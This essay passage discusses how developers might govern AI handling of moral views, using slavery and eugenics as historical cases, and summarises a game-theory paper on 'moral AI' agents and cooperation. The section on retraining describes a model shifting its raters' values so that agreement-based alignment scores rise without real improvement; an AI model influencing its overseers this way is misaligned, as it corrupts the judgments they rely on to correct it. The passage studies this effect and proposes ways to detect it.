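A developer could set different standards for discussing a view, recommending it and acting on it. If a chatbot describes a bad argument, the user can still reject it, whereas an AI agent that acts on the argument may do harm before anyone notices. So an AI might explain a view held by 3% of people to anyone who asks about the subject, recommend it only if it stands up to objections, and act on it only when someone with the authority to do so has agreed. Anthropic takes a version of this approach by combining free inquiry with conventional behaviour.

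The policy can be too restrictive or too permissive. An AI that would discuss the injustice of the Fugitive Slave Act with an Ohio farmer, but not help him hide a fugitive, would have been of little use to him. Discussion can also do harm, given how persuasive AI can be. In 1900, a chatbot that fairly presented the case for eugenics to millions of people who had never heard it might have persuaded some of them.

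Another approach is to look at who would suffer if the dissenter were wrong. Sterilisation was permanent, and its victims had almost no power to object. If Lay had been wrong about slavery, the main losers would have been slaveholders, who had plenty of power and could be compensated, as Parliament later showed. By this standard, an adviser should have demanded much stronger evidence from Francis Galton than from Lay.

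The approach works less well when people disagree about who can be harmed. Much of the abortion dispute, for example, is about whether the fetus counts. People with power can also get the facts wrong in their own favour, as Condorcet did about emancipation. An AI that had learned from writers like him could have applied the test carefully and still advised delay. It would also need evidence from the people the practice affected.

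### When the AI changes the values it learns from

Suppose the developer in the first example repeats the training with new raters every few years, and half of the new raters have adopted an answer the previous model gave them, while the other half are divided in the same way as the previous raters. If the penalty weight is 0.5 and the model starts each round evenly split between the answers, the share of raters who think keeping a slave is wrong falls from 3 per cent to about 1.5, then 0.8, then 0.4. With a weight of 1, the share would stay at 3 per cent, because the model would give each answer as often as the raters held it.

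A developer who measured alignment by how often the model agreed with its raters would see steady improvement, partly because the raters' own values were moving toward the model's. To detect this, the developer could ask raters for their own judgement before showing them any AI answer, or recruit people who have never consulted a chatbot on the subject. Such people will be harder to find if chatbots become the usual place to take moral questions, and chatbots could still influence them through friends who use them.

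AI could also change a population's values without changing anyone's mind. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) describes a model in which people use AI agents to deal with one another. In every encounter, each side can cooperate or cheat. In the paper's example, each person gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

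Some people are selfish and care only about these payoffs. Others are conditional cooperators, who get an extra 3 units of satisfaction when both sides cooperate, so they are willing to cooperate if they expect the other side to. Nobody can see which type a stranger is. Everyone can choose between an unconstrained AI, which will cooperate or cheat as its user prefers, and a "moral AI", which can only cooperate. Each side sees which AI the other has chosen.

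Suppose that 40 per cent of people are conditional cooperators.

1. Without AI, they would cooperate only if they made up at least half of the population. At 40 per cent they don't trust strangers enough, so everybody cheats and everybody gets 1.
2. Moral AI lets a cooperator prove that she won't cheat. Other cooperators then cooperate with her. On the paper's formulas, 70 per cent of the cooperators choose it.
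3. Selfish people see that she can't cheat, and they cheat her. They get 2.12 on average, while the cooperators get 1.31.
4. Ao and Wu assume that a type becomes more common if it does better materially. Both types do better than they did without AI, but the selfish gain more, so the share of cooperators shrinks.
5. With fewer cooperators to meet, moral AI becomes less worthwhile. When they make up 20 per cent of the population, only a fifth of them still use it. At about 17 per cent nobody does, and everyone is cheating again.

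Without moral AI, the two types would have kept getting 1 each, and the cooperators' share would have stayed at 40 per cent. Instead, their share falls to less than half of that, because a technology that suited their values exposed them to people who didn't share those values.

Making the moral AI less visible slows the decline in cooperators. If people could see which AI a stranger was using only half of the time, the moral AI would lose its appeal sooner, and the decline would stop when cooperators were a third of the population. If the AI's restriction failed in a tenth of encounters, however, the occasional chance to cheat would keep it attractive for longer, and cooperators could fall to about 15.5 per cent.

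The result has little direct bearing on moral advice, because Ao and Wu's moral AI restricts what its users can do and doesn't argue with them about right and wrong. Cooperation also isn't always good, since slave traders cooperated very effectively. The weakest assumption when applied to the history of reform is that values spread only by making people better off. The Quakers expelled Lay for his views, but his views spread anyway, because people can come to admire someone or accept his reasons without expecting to gain from it.

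Ao and Wu's model does include one condition that mattered in that history, the freedom to refuse to deal with someone. When people can refuse anyone whose AI might cheat, one possible outcome is that everybody adopts the moral AI, because selfish people want others to deal with them too. Both types then get 3, and the cooperators stop declining. The Quakers put similar pressure on people when they expelled members who kept slaves, as did the many British households that refused to buy slave-grown sugar. But this version of the model also has stable outcomes in which selfish people still do better, and the mathematics doesn't determine which outcome a society will reach.
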